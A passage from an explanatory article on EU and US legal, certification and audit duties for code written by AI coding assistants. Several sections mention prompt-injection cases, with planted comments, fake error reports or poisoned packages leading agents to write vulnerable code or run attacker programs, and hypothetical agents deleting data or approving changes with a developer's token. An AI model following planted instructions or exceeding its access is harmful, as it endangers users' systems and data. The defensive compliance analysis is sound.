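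If the shop learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using its app to collect other customers' invoices, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. If the shop had found the missing check itself and had no evidence that a malicious actor had exploited the flaw, it would have had to fix the function but not report it.

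By contrast, the shop might have to report a planted backdoor before anyone used it, because the Act counts an incident as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product. A missing check is harder to classify, because planted text can cause an omission without adding malicious code.

The definition also covers malicious code on users' own systems. If a fake error report made an installed agent run an attacker's program on a customer's computer, the agent's vendor could be required to send a warning within 24 hours. Vendors usually say that users are responsible for approving commands, but that would not remove this duty.

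### Open-source software

The CRA does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they don't control. Orrick explains that whoever publishes the software and controls its releases is responsible for it, but becomes a manufacturer only by supplying it commercially, for example by charging for it. A volunteer who accepts an assistant's insecure suggestion into a free library has no duties under the Act.

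Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use can be *stewards*, which have lighter duties. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards as reporting "once applicable", whereas manufacturers must already report. The part of the Act that requires stewards to report applies from December 2027.

A company that builds the volunteer's library into a commercial product must exercise due diligence over it. The Act suggests checking the library's history of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running additional security tests. If the company finds a vulnerability, it must tell the maintainer, deal with the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written.

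These checks matter when planted text leads an agent to choose an attacker's package. A package that appeared last week will have no entry in a vulnerability database, so its short update history is a better warning. Code that the assistant writes directly is probably the company's own code rather than a third-party component, but the company must secure the finished product either way.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

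The CRA lets authorities act against insecure products. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states implement through national law, covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. The revised rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

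To establish liability, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A manufacturer therefore gains little by showing that an AI assistant wrote the code or that a developer reviewed it carefully.

The new directive covers more software than the CRA. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products in scope, so the shop's website could qualify even without an app. But the directive compensates only for death and injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Ben could not claim under it merely because Anna saw his invoice, and would have to rely on data protection law instead. If an assistant left a safety check out of a heating controller and the controller started a fire, the directive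 would clearly apply.

It is less clear whether the homeowner could also claim against the assistant's vendor. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that Recital 13 treats developers of software and AI systems as manufacturers, but the recital also classes bare source code as information rather than a product. The vendor could argue that the assistant only supplied text, which the controller's maker turned into a product. The vendor's position would be weaker if its agent directly deleted a hobbyist's family photographs, because the assistant would then be the product that caused the damage. In that case, terms of use cannot exclude the vendor's liability to the injured person. If the agent deleted a company's customer database, the company would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other law.

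Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. A company that cannot show how it tested and approved a change may therefore lose in court even if the change was sound.

### US federal suppliers

Under President Biden, US federal agencies had to obtain a standard form from software suppliers attesting that they followed secure development practices drawn from NIST's framework. The Office of Management and Budget ended that requirement on 23 January 2026. Its memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of software on the agency's network.

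Agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their own risks, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). They may still use the old form. A supplier's duties therefore depend largely on its contract with each agency, and one agency may ask about AI-written code while another does not.

Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* quotes the memo's criticism that the old system's processes "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The criticism is partly fair, because the form recorded suppliers' statements about their own practices, and a supplier could answer truthfully and still ship the invoice function. But removing a weak common requirement does not create a stronger one, and each agency may now ask suppliers different questions. A supplier that knowingly makes a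 false statement about its security to win or keep a federal contract can still face a claim under the False Claims Act.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems largely according to their use. Writing code is not on its list of high-risk uses, so an ordinary coding assistant does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A program does not become an AI system just because an AI tool wrote it.

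The Act does cover companies that supply the underlying general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models themselves from attack. These duties might make a model harder to mislead, but they set no limit on how often it may write vulnerable code. A company that only builds an assistant on another company's model does not normally take on the supplier's duties.

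A system's intended use can make it high-risk under the AI Act. An assistant sold to an employer for scoring its developers' performance could be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers. If a bank used a coding assistant to build an AI system for credit scoring, that system would be high-risk regardless of who or what wrote its code. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a high-risk system that falls under both laws and demonstrably meets the CRA's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

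### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 examine

Buyers often ask an assistant's vendor for a certificate or an audit report. One such certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the organisation has set policies and responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, implemented its chosen controls and corrected problems. Certificates typically last three years, with further audits in between.

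In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the failures the accountant found.

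A buyer could learn from a SOC 2 report whether the vendor restricts its employees' access to customers' code. The auditor would not normally test whether a planted comment can mislead the assistant. The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as removing former employees' accounts, and a buyer who reads only the auditor's opinion will miss them.

Munir and colleagues note that IBM releases its Granite 4.0 models with ISO/IEC 42001 certification and cryptographic signatures. In the attack condition, the two Granite 4.0 models they tested produced vulnerable code in 84.1% and 92.3% of cases. An older Granite coding model did so in 86.7% of cases, so the newer releases showed no clear improvement, although the models also differed in specialisation.

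These results are compatible with the certificate, because the standard sets no maximum rate of vulnerable output. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses and manages risks without running 700 web applications through its model. The signatures only show that a downloaded model is the one IBM released. The test results would matter for certification if IBM had set a limit for such failures and ignored results that exceeded it, or had never considered planted instructions as a risk, but the experiment shows neither. A buyer who wants to know how a model responds to hostile comments would need test results on that question.

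### One control from requirement to evidence

OWASP recommends requiring explicit approval for any change to a rules file. Suppose the shop turns this into a requirement that either Maria or Omar must approve every such change. On GitHub, it lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS:

```
AGENTS.md              @maria @omar
CLAUDE.md              @maria @omar
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @maria @omar
```

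The first two lines cover files with those names in any folder. The third stops somebody from quietly changing the list of reviewers. The shop needs two reviewers because GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests.

This file alone only triggers a review request. To make the review mandatory, the shop must also set a rule on its main branch that requires a pull request and an approval from a listed owner. The rule should cancel earlier approvals when someone adds new changes, and nobody should be allowed to bypass it.

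Each change then leaves a pull request that shows its author, exact text, reviewer, time of approval and the version approved. Separate logs record changes to the rule itself. GitHub keeps an organisation's audit log for only about six months, so a company that expects an audit covering a full year should export the log.

An auditor should start from the project's history instead of the list of approved pull requests, because a change that avoided review would be missing from that list. Suppose the history shows 14 changes to rules files in a year:

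| Question for each change | Evidence | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maria or Omar approve it? | Reviews on the pull request | 13 of 14; an administrator bypassed the rule once |
| Was the reviewer someone other than the author? | Names on the pull request | Yes, for all 13 |
| Did the approval cover the final version? | Identifiers of the approved and merged versions | 12 of 13; one author added a line after approval |
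| Was the rule active at the time? | History of CODEOWNERS and log of settings | Yes, but it did not cancel old approvals until March |

The control therefore worked for 12 of the 14 changes. The auditor can also try to merge a harmless change without approval and confirm that GitHub blocks it. The order of lines in CODEOWNERS is worth checking too, because GitHub uses only the last line that matches a file, so a general line at the bottom can replace Maria and Omar with someone else.

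Even 14 out of 14 would not prove that the rules files were safe. The record shows that Maria's account approved a particular version at a particular time, not that she read the file or would have recognised harmful advice that never mentions security. If an agent had her access token, it could have approved a colleague's change in her name. Developers may also have personal rules files outside the project, which this control does not cover. The record also has no evidence about the code that agents wrote while following the approved rules.

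### The Linux kernel's rules

Open-source projects can set their own rules for AI tools. The Linux kernel's documentation on coding assistants makes the person who submits a change responsible for it. That person must review all AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible and add a "Signed-off-by" line with their own name. This line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify that, so an AI agent must not add the line.

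Under the policy, contributors should also credit the tool in an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. OWASP recommends a similar audit trail that records the tool, the model version and the developer who approved each AI-generated change. If researchers later found that one model often made a particular mistake, maintainers could search for contributions made with it. However, the line depends on contributors being honest, and it does not record which files, web pages or rules were in the model's context.

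The sign-off establishes who is responsible within the project, but it does not guarantee security. Under the CRA, a volunteer who contributes to the kernel without controlling its releases does not become its manufacturer. A company that sells a router running Linux is the router's manufacturer and must deal with vulnerabilities in the kernel it ships, even if a volunteer's AI assistant wrote the vulnerable code.
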